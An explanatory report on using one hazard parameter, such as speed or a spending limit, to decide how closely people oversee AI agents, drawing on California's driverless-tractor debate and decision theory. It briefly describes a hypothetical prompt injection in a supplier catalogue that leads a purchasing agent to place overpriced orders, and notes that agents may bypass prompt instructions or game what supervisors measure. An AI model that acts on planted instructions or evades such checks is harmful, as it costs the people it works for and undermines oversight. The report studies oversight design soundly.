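# Using a single hazard parameter to decide how closely people must oversee an AI agent

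## A speed rule for farm machines, and the same question about AI agents

Section 3441 of California's workplace safety rules (Title 8 of the California Code of Regulations) governs how people may operate farm equipment. As a general rule, subsection (b) of the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Operation of Agricultural Equipment* requires an operator at the controls of self-propelled equipment moving under its own power. The department defines such equipment as mobile equipment with locomotive power built into it, which includes a tractor but not the trailer behind it. According to the website Safe at Work CA, the rule is meant to prevent the "driverless tractor", where a driver gets down from a moving tractor to help the field workers and nobody is left to stop it if someone falls in front.

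The operator may be stationed somewhere on the vehicle other than the normal driving seat if the controls for starting, accelerating, slowing and stopping are close at hand. Steering controls must be there too if the machine travels faster than two miles per hour or needs steering that the ground or furrow does not provide. Seedling planters and similar equipment traveling at two miles per hour or less need only a control at the operator's work station that stops the machine immediately.

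Only one class of machine may run with its operator on foot. Furrow-guided equipment follows the trenches between crop rows, which hold it on course. Its operator may leave it and walk alongside if four conditions all hold:

1. The operator has a good view of the machine's course and of any employees in the immediate vicinity.
2. The brake and throttle controls, and the steering controls if there are any, extend within easy reach of the operator's station.
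3. The operator is no more than 10 feet from those controls and does not have to climb over or onto anything to use them.
4. The machine is travelling at no more than two miles per hour, which is about three feet per second and slower than most people walk.

Speed is only one of the four conditions, though it looks most like a single adjustable parameter because it is a measurable property of the machine that varies continuously. The 10-foot limit is also a number, but it governs where the operator stands, and whether the operator has a "good view" is a matter of judgment. A machine moving at half a mile per hour still breaks the rule if its operator cannot see the workers ahead of it. So does a slow machine that needs someone to steer it, because the exception covers only equipment that the furrow guides. Nor is two miles per hour a general safety limit for farm work. Elsewhere in the same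 section, tractors carrying irrigation workers may travel at up to five miles per hour, but the driver must stay in the seat, the passengers must wear belts and the field may slope by no more than 5%.

Coryell (2026) reported in *Safety standards could be preventing greater safety in Mendocino County's vineyards?* that people now disagree about whether the operator rule suits machines built to work without a driver. For machines that do have an operator, the rule allows looser supervision in exchange for limits that an inspector can check. People who deploy AI agents would like a similar bargain.

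### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. There is no agreed definition, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), but agents usually plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software that equips the model with tools. The model picks an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next action.

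For example, the manager of a small firm might give an office agent access to the company mailbox, the shared drive and a payment card, and ask it to answer suppliers' outstanding messages, file their invoices and reorder whatever is running low. The agent reads 120 messages, moves 60 attachments into folders, deletes 15 files that look like duplicates, sends 25 replies and places three orders. Nearly all of these 223 actions are harmless, but one deleted file might be the only signed copy of a contract, one reply might send a confidential price list to the wrong firm, and one order might be for 400 boxes of paper when the manager wanted 40. NIST lists managing email, managing calendars and shopping among the things agents already do, and notes that they can work on their own for hours.

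The danger depends on more than the model. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, treat an agent as a configuration of the model, the software around it (which they call the harness), the environment it acts on, and the user or institution that delegates authority to it. Without a payment card and with read-only access to the shared drive, the same model can no longer overspend or lose a contract, a difference that measuring the model by itself would not show.

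### Forms of oversight, from closest to loosest

Closeness of oversight means how often and how early a person checks what an agent does, and what power they have to stop it. Four forms of oversight cover most of the range. Their order is approximate, because someone watching live sees more than someone who approved a plan, but checks at a later stage.

The closest form of oversight is approval before each action. The agent stops at an approval gate, where it must wait for a person to allow or refuse the action. The office agent would stop 223 times. This safeguard depends on the person's attention, and Zhu and Cai point out that someone shown every call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. The wording of the request also matters. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) objects to the bare prompt "allow this action?" because the person cannot see what authority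 they are lending.

Most systems put gates in front of only some actions. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, which IMDA describes, can read files without approval but needs approval to edit them. That approval expires at the end of the session, while approval for a shell command can last for the whole project. If a later command looks suspicious, the system can ask again even if the user has already allowed that kind of command. A gate also doesn't have to stop all of an agent's work. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes that software trace which planned actions depend on the one awaiting permission and suspend only those, so the office agent could keep filing invoices while an order for paper waits.

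Approval of a plan comes next: the agent sets out what it intends to do, and the person corrects the plan before letting it run. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers, who put real effort into this stage. They drafted designs with the agent and split large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately, partly to avoid repairs later. But a person reviewing a plan can't catch what it leaves out. For example, "Reorder paper" doesn't show whether the agent will buy 40 boxes or 400. The agent may also depart from the plan. One developer described an agent that made an important technical decision, forgot it hours later and made a different one. Even so, several developers judged the finished work partly by how good the plan had looked.

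In live monitoring, which seems the natural counterpart of walking beside the machine, the agent works without waiting while a person watches and can interrupt. The 17 developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed hardly ever did this. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning as it worked, and the few who checked the logs skimmed them. The researchers suspect that small tasks finished too quickly to be worth watching. Interrupting did not work well either, and one developer found it easier to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again than to correct it partway through. The evidence is thin, because 12 of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents were weaker. Still, watching gets harder as agents get faster. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) expresses doubt that people can effectively oversee agents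 that act at superhuman speed and pass work among themselves.

The loosest form of oversight is review afterwards, in which a person inspects the finished work, or a sample of it, and corrects what is wrong. Dayos, an automation company in IMDA's framework, lets an agent handle password resets and similar requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section of them biweekly. Review afterwards can also be strict. One developer in the Microsoft study read and approved every line of code for serious projects, while others let agents "run wild" on prototypes. But review afterwards cannot undo a sent email or a completed payment. *AI Agents Under EU Law* considers it insufficient on its own for such actions if the remaining risk is unacceptable. Similarly, Zhu and Cai write that when an agent asks for approval only after doing something irreversible, the person has been notified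 but has no control.

People also set limits before the agent starts. One of the developers kept a list of things the agent must never delete. A limit like this can determine in advance which actions will be checked and how, though it does not itself check any particular action.

### Hazard parameters, proxies and thresholds

A hazard parameter is one observable quantity that people use to decide how closely they must supervise something dangerous. A threshold is the value at which closer oversight begins. For the operator walking beside a furrow-guided machine, the hazard parameter is ground speed and the threshold is two miles per hour. The operator has to get back on if the machine goes faster than that. The manager of the small firm could let the office agent place orders of up to $150 without approval and require approval for anything larger.

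Speed and price are proxies, which are quantities people measure because they cannot directly measure the one that matters. Here, that is expected harm, meaning how bad the possible outcomes are, each weighted by how likely it is. A proxy can be too strict or too lenient. A routine $900 order from the usual supplier would wait for the manager although it endangers nobody, while the email with the confidential price list would pass under any spending threshold because it costs nothing to send.

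A single number is attractive mainly because people cannot check everything agents do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that approving each action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer chains of them, and recommends human decisions at defined points instead. IMDA likewise calls continuous oversight of all agent work impractical at scale. Paying someone to watch an agent all day also removes much of a firm's reason for having one. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) would let routine work proceed inside a declared envelope, partly because reviewers judge worse when requests come too often (approval fatigue).

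*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that intervening in every action takes away the autonomy that made the agent worth using, while intervening only on overall patterns is too coarse, because some patterns become clear only after the harm. It proposes that people specify rules, values and conditions for escalation before the agent starts work. A threshold is about the simplest rule of that kind, but people still have to decide where to set it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* treats that as an unsolved research problem, since people approve mechanically when there are too many prompts, and when there are too few, a prompt can arrive after an irreversible step.

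Software can also enforce a number more easily than an ordinary instruction. Zhu and Cai give the example of "Handle my travel", which sets no spending ceiling and leaves open whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket. They want a separate layer of software to turn such requests into named resources, permitted operations, and limits on value and time. For higher-risk actions, IMDA prefers limits built into the system over instructions in the prompt, which an agent may bypass or "forget". Its framework describes Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company that declares a ceiling on the total bank transfer before each monthly run of its payroll agent. Secure hardware blocks any action outside the agent's authority and logs the attempt.

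Such a record makes auditing possible. Anyone with the office agent's logs could check whether each order above $150 had the manager's approval, though they could not check in the same way whether the agent had spent sensibly.

The case against relying on one number is already visible in the guidance. IMDA lists ten factors that bear on the risk of using an agent, five for how severe a failure would be and five for how likely it is, and says the list is not exhaustive. Zhu and Cai, writing about agents that run laboratory equipment, argue that no single autonomy level can capture what their safety requires. A lone hazard parameter would have to track most of those factors at once, or else other conditions would have to hold the rest roughly steady, as the furrow, the clear view and the 10 feet do for speed. How far each of the following candidates can go towards that is the subject of the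 rest of this report:

- Action rate is the number of actions an agent takes in a given time, and a rate limit caps it.
- Run length is how long an agent works between one human check and the next.
- Reversibility is whether someone can undo an action's effects within a stated time and at a stated cost.
- A spending limit caps the money an agent may commit, per purchase or in total, before a person has to agree.
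- Privilege is what an agent's credentials and surroundings allow it to read, change or reach, whether or not it ever does so.
- An autonomy level grades the agent as a whole, by how much it does without a person's involvement.

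## Why speed works for machines, and where it stopped being enough

Ground speed affects both how much time people have to prevent an accident and how badly the machine hurts someone if they fail. Suppose a worker trips ten feet in front of a machine, and the operator needs 1.5 seconds to notice and hit the stop control. At two miles per hour, the machine would take about 3.4 seconds to reach the worker. It moves 4.4 feet before the operator hits the control, which leaves more than five feet for braking. At five miles per hour, the machine reaches the worker in about 1.4 seconds, before the operator has hit the control.

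Braking adds to the distance. A machine that slows at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* travels *v*²/(2*a*) before it stops, so doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance. The energy of an impact also grows with the square of speed, because a machine of mass *m* has kinetic energy ½*mv*². Going from two to five miles per hour multiplies that energy by 6.25.

The two-mile-per-hour limit also lets an operator on foot who falls behind catch up with the controls by walking. At five miles per hour, they would have to run along a furrow.

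### The formula for robots that work near people

Factories that put robot arms next to people use a more exact version of this reasoning. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization, covers four ways for a robot and a person to share a workspace. One is power and force limiting, which allows contact but restricts how hard the robot can press or strike. Another is speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors track the person and the robot slows or stops before they get too close. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, give the specification's formula for how close is too close:

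Sp(t₀) = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Sp is the protective separation distance at the present moment, t₀. The table below defines the other terms and gives their values for a robot moving at 0.5 and at 1.0 meters per second. The example assumes the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react (Tr) and then brakes at 2.5 meters per second squared. Its stopping time (Ts) is therefore 0.2 seconds at the lower speed and 0.4 seconds at the higher one. The values for C, Zd and Zr are also illustrative.

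| Term | What it covers | At 0.5 m/s | At 1.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sh | How far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops: 1.6 × (Tr + Ts) | 0.48 m | 0.80 m |
| Sr | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake: speed × Tr | 0.05 m | 0.10 m |
| Ss | How far the robot moves while braking | 0.05 m | 0.20 m |
| C | How far a hand or other body part can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
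| Zd | Uncertainty about the person's position | 0.08 m | 0.08 m |
| Zr | Uncertainty about the robot's position | 0.02 m | 0.02 m |
| Sp | Total | 0.88 m | 1.40 m |

The 1.6 in the first row is the walking speed, in meters per second, that designers use when they don't measure the person's actual speed. Doubling the robot's speed adds 52 centimeters to the distance. Braking distance quadruples, but 32 of the 52 centimeters come from the person, who has more time to walk towards the robot before it stops.

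Designers may calculate one fixed distance from worst-case values, or have the controller recalculate it as the robot and the person move. In the second case, Sh becomes the integral of the person's measured speed over the reaction and stopping time, and the robot's terms become integrals of its speed. The farm rule is closer to the fixed kind because it sets one speed and one distance for every furrow-guided machine. But its distance keeps the operator near the controls, while Sp keeps people away from the robot.

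### Four tests of a good hazard parameter

Four properties make speed a good hazard parameter, and they can serve as tests for any quantity that someone proposes for AI agents:

1. An instrument can read it. An inspector with a radar gun and a driver with a speedometer should get the same figure, and neither has to judge whether the machine looked safe.
2. It has a causal effect on both the severity of an accident and the time people have to intervene. A correlation would not be enough. Expensive tractors may be more dangerous than cheap ones because they tend to be bigger, but a discount wouldn't make one safer. Slowing it down would.
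3. A device can cap it. A governor, which holds an engine below a set speed, works whether or not the operator is paying attention.
4. The machine has no interest in misreporting it. A driver in a hurry might tamper with a governor, but the tractor itself will not learn to creep along whenever an inspector is watching.

Robot cells add some protection on the last point by keeping the measurement separate from the machine. Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, assign the monitoring to external observer systems built into the cell. For a tractor, this separation mostly guards against faulty equipment, but it would matter more for a system that can work out what its supervisors are measuring.

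### Machines with no operator to react

A low speed gives extra seconds, but they help only if a person or device uses them to stop the machine. The farm rule could allow less close oversight at lower speeds because it kept an operator within ten feet of the controls. Since 2018, manufacturers have been asking California to allow machines without such an operator.

The Association of Equipment Manufacturers made the first request. It proposed adding one sentence that would have let the operator be off the equipment as long as they followed the manufacturer's instructions. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board (2019), which writes California's workplace safety rules, refused. Cal/OSHA, the agency that enforces those rules, had found very little data to establish a safety record. The board's staff also cited the almost limitless variety of automated farm machines, including a cart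 that collects grain from a working combine and a robotic milker that cows can visit when they like. Ground speed gives some indication of how dangerous the cart is, but none of how dangerous the milker is. An earlier draft from the board would have set up a committee to discuss the issues, but the final decision dropped that plan.

Monarch Tractor, a California company that made tractors able to run with or without a driver, tried again in December 2021 with a much more detailed proposal. Each technology would first run for up to 500 hours or a year with an operator on board. It would then run for another 500 hours, across all four seasons, with nobody on board and a remote operator on site who received an alert whenever the tractor detected an obstacle. A single close call at either stage would prevent it from advancing. The proposal also included warning signs, emergency stop buttons,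 sensors to detect people and a system to keep the tractor inside its working area.

Monarch's conditions contained no speed limit. Instead, the tractor had to stop completely before anyone got within seven feet of it, whatever job it was doing. The permissible speed therefore depends on how far away its sensors can detect a person. Suppose the tractor takes half a second to react and brakes at two meters per second squared, while a person walks towards it at 1.6 meters per second. Without allowances for measurement error, the robot formula requires the tractor to detect the person about 14 feet away at two miles per hour, and about 23 feet away at five. A machine with better sensors can therefore go faster under the same seven-foot rule. But the rule also depends on those sensors working, which is much harder for an inspector to check than a speedometer reading.

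The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board (2022) refused this petition as well. Cal/OSHA considered the data too scarce to conclude that an autonomous tractor was as safe as one with a human operator. It had recently granted Monarch a temporary experimental variance, which is permission to depart from a rule to test an alternative, and the board chose to wait for the results. According to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board blocks driverless tractors in California*, some members also criticized the trial for leaving out farmworker unions and labor advocates, who represent the people the tractors might hit.

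The trial did not supply the missing evidence about safety around workers. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Monarch laid off 97 workers in November 2025, but Michael Miiller, who represented winegrape growers on a later advisory committee, said the company's collapse made no difference. He said unions wanted data from California farms that no one could legally collect, because the operator rule barred the unsupervised work needed to produce it. This is the growers' account, and two farmworker organizations on the committee did not answer the newspaper's questions about it. It is consistent with the committee's finding, reported by Agri-Pulse, that by late 2025 there was still almost no hard data on injuries from autonomous tractors in California or abroad, largely because accident reports don't separate them from ordinary tractors.

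### Weight, power and whether anyone is there

In an August 2024 memo to the board, Cal/OSHA proposed to start collecting data around people with a class of "lightweight, low-power and slow" vehicles. Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Flash Report* describes these as weighing under 500 pounds, with 20 horsepower and a top speed of two miles per hour. The agency kept the old speed threshold but added weight and power to its criteria for a machine safe enough to try.

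The reason for adding weight is in the energy formula. Two miles per hour is 0.894 meters per second. A machine at the proposed weight limit, 227 kilograms, carries about 91 joules at that speed:

½ × 227 × 0.894² ≈ 91 J

A 3,000-kilogram tractor at the same speed carries about 1,200 joules, 13 times as much as the small machine. A 10-kilogram sack would have to fall a little under one meter to match the small machine's energy and about 12 meters to match the tractor's. The tractor would have to slow to about 0.55 miles per hour to carry as little energy as the small machine, so a speed limit works as a measure of severity only among machines of similar weight.

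Even energy is an incomplete measure of hazard, because a slow machine that has pinned someone can keep pushing and may also be driving blades or other tools. Engine power is a rough proxy for these dangers.

Very few useful machines met all three limits. Cal-OSHA Reporter compared the limits with ordinary ride-on lawn mowers, which weigh 300 to 700 pounds and have 13 to 24 horsepower, and concluded that farms would probably find them impossible to meet. When the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board discussed the memo in November 2024, a representative of the equipment manufacturers said he thought none of the machines board members had seen on a tour the month before would qualify. The winegrape growers' representative said that California's Department of Motor Vehicles does not study self-driving cars by watching mini carts on a closed racetrack.

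Joseph Alioto, the board's chair, doubted that such small machines would produce much useful data. The same problem would arise with AI agents, because a low threshold is safe partly because it excludes the cases people most need to learn about. If the small firm's office agent may place only $5 orders, people can learn little from its record about how it would handle a $5,000 order.

Alioto also questioned the limits themselves. He said weight and speed might be less directly related to protecting people than they appeared, though he did not think they were arbitrary. His example was pesticide spraying. Farms already clear everyone else from the area before they spray, so the driver is the person most likely to breathe in the chemicals. A large autonomous sprayer would break every limit in the memo, but it would take the one worker at risk out of the area.

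Farmworker advocates were more sympathetic to starting with light, slow vehicles. Anne Katten of the California Rural Legal Assistance Foundation supported collecting data from them first, since a collision with a large vehicle can kill. She warned that dust, mud and branches could block or damage sensors and that patchy mobile coverage could interrupt remote control. She also feared that even light vehicles would push people to work faster, as she said had happened in warehouses. Limits on a vehicle's weight, power or speed would not prevent that harm.

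In the same memo, Cal/OSHA treated larger machines differently and said that farms could use driverless tractors if no workers were in the "zone of danger". A field without employees is not a workplace under the agency's jurisdiction, so there is no violation. Western Livestock Journal's *CA to revisit ban on driverless tractors* gives the example of an autonomous sprayer from the company GUSS, which treats orchards and vineyards with no workers on site. A three-ton tractor may therefore cross an empty field at any speed without a driver, but a small robot needs an operator to pass a worker even at half a mile per hour.

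This makes sense if expected harm is the chance that someone is within reach, times the chance that the machine hits them, times the severity of the injury. Speed affects the second and third factors. Clearing the field reduces the first to zero, at least for employees, so the other two no longer matter for them.

However, it is harder to measure whether anyone is within reach than to measure speed. People can walk into a field that was empty an hour ago. Katten wanted employers to have a policy for keeping workers out, with notification, training and signs. It is also unclear what counts as "empty". The Mendocino Voice described six robots, each weighing about 900 pounds, that treat vines with ultraviolet light at night in a vineyard near Hopland. The county's agricultural commissioner thought this was consistent with the empty-field reading, though she also said a person in the field controls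 the machines. Cal/OSHA had not confirmed her view.

Robot designers also have difficulty telling who or what is nearby. Himmelsbach and colleagues point out that existing sensor systems treat an approaching delivery cart like a person, so the robot slows down for both. They propose a shorter separation distance for carts, because hitting one costs only money, and they tested thermal cameras that could detect a person up to four meters away. How much a given speed matters depends on what is in the robot's way.

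### Four options and no new rule

The board decided in November 2024 to set up an advisory committee without restricting it to small machines. The committee met three times in 2025, and the staff then drew up four options, which Agri-Pulse described late that year. One would allow only light, low-powered, slow machines in fields with people, much as Cal/OSHA had suggested. Another would require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing, loosely following California's staged permits for self-driving cars. A third would require Cal/OSHA review of every autonomous machine before commercial use, and prompt reports of accidents and near misses. The fourth would make no new rule and leave companies to apply for variances case by case.

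Only the option for small machines would still use speed as a threshold, and it would combine speed with weight and power. The observer option would directly regulate how closely people oversee a machine. Under the approval option, officials would judge each machine as a whole. They could consider sensors, braking and working conditions, which no single number covers, but the agency would have to do far more work.

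Farm groups objected mainly to that work and to the delay. Miiller said applications from dozens of manufacturers and startups would overwhelm Cal/OSHA. Connie Bowen, an investor in farm technology, said young companies raise enough money to last about 18 months and could not survive a wait of a year or more for permits. The California Farm Bureau's Bryan Little wanted the state to accept machines that meet international safety standards. He called the existing ban absurd because it covers farms but not parks or roadsides, where similar machines already run without a rider. Several industry advocates wanted the state to make better use of variances instead of writing a new rule. That would be faster for companies that already have a product to test, but only Monarch had completed the variance process by then.

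Labor representatives wanted evidence first. Rob Carrion of Operating Engineers Local 3, a union with a seat on the committee, said that more information about incidents and near misses would lead to better decisions. John Shutske, an engineering professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who advised the committee, was among those who proposed combining several safeguards, including design standards, near-miss recorders, electronic boundaries, warnings to workers and a final performance review for models that would operate near people. These safeguards would address the unions' complaint better than a weight or speed limit, because the recorders would produce some of the data that everyone says is missing.

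Alioto said the staff report was only informational and that no decision was close. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* announced a stakeholder meeting on autonomous farm equipment for December 1, 2026, and listed the code sections under discussion as "TBD". As of December 5, the board had apparently not published an outcome, and the operator requirement from the 1970s was still in force.

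## The decision rule behind a threshold: expected harm against the cost of review

A review is worth doing if, on average, it prevents more harm than it costs. Suppose an agent proposes an action that has a probability *p* of being harmful and would cause a loss *L* if it were. If nobody reviews it, the expected loss is *pL*. A reviewer stops a share *d* of the harmful actions they see (the catch rate), so with review the expected loss falls to (1 − *d*)*pL*, but the review itself costs *c*. Reviewing is the cheaper choice when

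c + (1 − d)pL < pL

which simplifies to

p × L × d > c

The left side is the expected harm that review prevents. The right side should include all the costs of review, such as the reviewer's time, the delay and the occasional refusal of a harmless action. A reviewer who earns $40 an hour and spends 90 seconds on each request costs $1 per request in time alone, so reviewing all 223 of the office agent's actions would cost $223. If the reviewer catches half of the harmful actions, review is worthwhile only if the total expected loss from all 223 actions is more than $446.

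Most of an agent's actions probably don't need a review. Suppose the agent is about to send one email with a 2% chance of causing a $500 loss and make 1,000 file edits, each with a 2% chance of causing a $1 loss. The table assumes an illustrative catch rate of 0.5.

| | One email | One file edit | All 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without review | $10 | $0.02 | $20 |
| Expected loss that review prevents | $5 | $0.01 | $10 |
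| Cost of review at $1 per action | $1 | $1 | $1,000 |

The email is worth reviewing, but no individual edit is. A threshold on action rate would flag the edits instead of the email, because 1,000 edits in a few minutes is a much higher rate than one email. The rate is still somewhat informative here, since the edits' total expected loss is twice the email's. But checking the edits one at a time costs a hundred times what it saves. Having a person review a summary of the whole batch would be worthwhile if it cost less than $10 and still caught half of the bad edits.

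The rule settles only whether to review an action, not whether to allow it. If the reviewer caught just 5% of harmful emails, perhaps because they could not tell which price list was confidential, the $1 review would prevent only 50 cents of expected loss and would not be worth doing. The unreviewed email would still carry $10 of expected loss, so the firm should block it unless sending it is worth more than that.

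### From misread checks to learning to defer

C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation worked out a version of this rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters, such as the magnetic-ink numerals on checks. Agrawala (1977) reprinted his paper in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. Worn printing and electrical noise made some characters ambiguous, so Chow let the machine reject a character instead of naming it. He assigned a loss to every outcome, with the largest for a misreading, a smaller one for a rejection, and the smallest for a correct reading. The best machine chooses the decision with the lowest expected loss, which is sometimes to reject the character.

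When all misreadings cost the same, this reduces to a single threshold on the probability of error. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) relates the threshold to a ratio of costs:

(cost of rejecting − cost of a correct reading) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct reading)

Suppose a check-reading machine's correct readings cost nothing, each misreading costs $50, and paying a clerk to read a rejected check costs $1. The machine should then reject any character that it has more than a 2% chance of misreading.

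*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the more general form of Chow's rule, which is to reject a case when its expected loss is at least *c*, the cost of rejecting it. For an agent's action, that means reviewing when *pL* ≥ *c*. The formula has no catch rate because *c* stays the same however well the person handles the case.

Later work on "learning to defer" also accounts for the expert's mistakes. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, trace this research from Chow to papers from 2018 and 2020. In the version they use, a machine should hand a case to an expert when its expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least *c*. An unreviewed action has an expected loss of *pL* and a reviewed one has (1 − *d*)*pL*. The difference is *pLd*, which gives the rule at the start of this section.

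The catch rate can greatly change which actions are worth reviewing. If a review costs $1 and the reviewer catches 10% of harmful actions, review is worth its cost only when the expected loss is above $10, but Chow's simpler rule would send the reviewer every action with an expected loss of at least $1. The catch rate also has to be up to date. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) considers experts whose reliability changes over time and shows that the machine should compare its accuracy with the expert's current accuracy.

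### When one observable can stand in for the rule

Operators rarely know *p*, *L* and *d* for each action. One observable quantity can replace the left side of the rule if it ranks actions in the same order as the expected harm that review would prevent. A threshold on that quantity then separates the actions worth reviewing from the rest. If reviews become more expensive, the operator only has to raise the threshold.

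This assumes every review costs the same. If an email takes ten seconds to check and a contract takes an hour, the observable has to rank actions by *pLd*/*c* instead.

If the cost of review never changes, the observable only has to put each action on the correct side of one threshold, and the operator doesn't need a perfect ranking. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes this point about Chow's rule. If a program should name a category whenever it is more than 80% likely to be right, it doesn't matter whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. But the full ranking matters when the number of reviews is limited. A manager with time for 20 reviews a day should spend them on the 20 actions where review prevents the most harm, so the cutoff will be different on a busy day.

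Price can meet the ranking condition when purchases are similar. If all orders are about equally likely to be wrong, a reviewer is about equally likely to catch each error, and a wrong order wastes its full price, then a more expensive order always deserves review more than a cheaper one. The condition fails once the operator applies the same threshold to emails, which cost nothing to send.

Even ground speed meets this condition only up to a point, because a faster machine does more damage but is also harder to stop in time, which lowers *d*. Ranking machines by speed may therefore match their expected harm but not the harm that watching them would prevent. California's rule deals with this by putting the operator back at the controls of faster machines. If an agent finishes its work before anyone can read a request, slowing it down or blocking some of its actions may help more than adding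 a reviewer.

### Estimating the harm or measuring something simpler

Software can read price and action rate directly, but someone has to calculate expected harm from several estimates before comparing it with a threshold.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an escalation rule in which the agent asks a person if its chance of success is below a set level, if the action is on a list of irreversible actions, or if the cost is over a spending limit. The agent has to estimate its chance of success for each action, but it can check the other two conditions directly. Suppose the limits are 90% and $150, the actions are not on the irreversible list, a wrong order wastes its full price, and a reviewer catches half of wrong orders. A $149 order with a 9% chance of being wrong goes through without review, although review would prevent $6.71 of expected loss. A $151 order with a 0.1%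 chance of being wrong has to wait for review, although review would prevent only about eight cents. Multiplying the probability of an error by the loss would sort both orders correctly.

But a raw threshold is much easier to apply and audit. Expected harm fails the first of the four tests that speed passes, because no instrument can measure it. Reviewers can therefore disagree about it in a way that two inspectors with radar guns would not. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label 125 actions by a coding agent, many of them deliberately hard to judge. The "pragmatic" reviewer labeled 87 actions safe and the "cautious" one only 45. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones.

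Errors in the estimates also change which actions get reviewed. The email in the example is worth a $1 review when *p* is above 0.4%, so an agent that underestimates the 2% risk by a factor of more than five will send it unchecked. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. An operator could similarly set separate thresholds for emails, orders and file edits, to correct a consistent error in the estimates for one without affecting the others.

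A raw threshold also depends on an estimate, but someone makes it earlier, when they pick the number. If a review costs $1 and catches half of the bad orders, the office manager's $150 limit makes sense if about one order in 75 is wrong. A manager who thinks only one in 500 is wrong should raise the limit to $1,000.

Expected harm may also be the wrong quantity to calculate when some losses are unbearable. A certain loss of $5 and a one-in-100,000 chance of losing $500,000 have the same expected value, but the second could close a small firm. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) describes a gate that lets an action proceed only if it passes two tests. Its expected loss must be no higher than a fixed limit or the cost of not acting, whichever is lower, and the probability of a loss above the fixed limit must be small enough. The second test could block the $500,000 gamble but allow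 the $5 loss.

The agent may also have better information about *p* than the person deciding. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot about to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors detect that the shelf bracket is failing, which the operator can't see from the floor. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. A safe retrieval gains 430 points and a hazardous one loses 840, so she expects to gain 49 points by letting the robot continue. She would intervene only if she thought the chance of a hazard was above about 34%.

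The model builds on the game in *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), where a person cannot override an agent that acts without asking. The robot can ask the operator for help at a penalty of 100 points, but it expects her to let the retrieval go ahead anyway, so it doesn't ask. If the operator instead treats a request as evidence that the robot has found something wrong, she stops the retrieval, and Tong calculates that the pair would be 96 points better off on average. A threshold on *p* therefore works better if the reviewer updates *p* when a request arrives.

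### When unreviewed errors spread

The basic rule treats each action separately, so it understates the harm if one mistake leads to others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that may place orders of up to 50,000 rupees. A supplier's catalogue page contains text telling readers to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows this instruction and places 40 orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review, all within its limit.

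Their model gives the average cost per action when a share *a* of the agent's actions goes unreviewed:

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

The first term is the cost of reviewing the rest. In the second, *h* is the expected harm from one unreviewed action before any spreading, which is *pL* in the basic rule. The propagation parameter *β* describes how much that harm grows as more of the agent's other actions also go unreviewed. To find the cheapest share, differentiate with respect to *a* and set the result to zero:

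T′(a) = −c + h + 2βha = 0

a* = (c − h) / (2βh)

The second derivative, 2*βh*, is positive if errors spread, so this is a minimum. It is usable only if it lies between 0 and 1, which requires *h* < *c* < *h*(1 + 2*β*). If the harm per action is at least the cost of review, the operator should review everything. If review costs more than *h*(1 + 2*β*), they should review nothing. With *β* = 0 the cost is a straight line, so the operator should review either everything or nothing, as with identical actions under the basic rule.

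Darapaneni and colleagues calculate the share of actions that should go unreviewed for three agents, using *β* = 1.5. For a low-stakes agent, they find a share of 78%. They describe this agent's harm per action as a third of the review cost, but a ratio of exactly a third gives 67%, and 78% corresponds to a ratio of 0.3. For a medium-stakes agent with a ratio of 0.8, the share is only 8%. For a high-stakes agent whose harm per action exceeds the review cost, the share is zero.

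These shares don't need to be exact. If a review costs $1, the low-stakes agent costs about 73 cents per action at the optimum and 75 cents with no review. The medium-stakes agent costs 99 cents at the optimum and $1 with full review, but $2 with no review. Choosing the wrong extreme is therefore a much larger mistake, though an operator with only rough estimates could still avoid it.

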